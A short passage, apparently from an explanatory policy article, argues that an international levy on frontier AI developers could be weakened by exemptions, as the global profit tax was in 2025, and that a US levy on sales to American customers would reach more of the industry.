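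Such an agreement can weaken, as the one on the profit tax did in 2025. The other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American-owned companies from the tax's main top-up rules after the United States threatened a retaliatory tax. An AI levy with the same exemption would miss most frontier developers outside China. The United States could do far more by itself, since a levy on sales to American customers would cover a large part of the industry's revenue and treat foreign and American developers alike. Few developers would give up that market to avoid a 0.5% levy.
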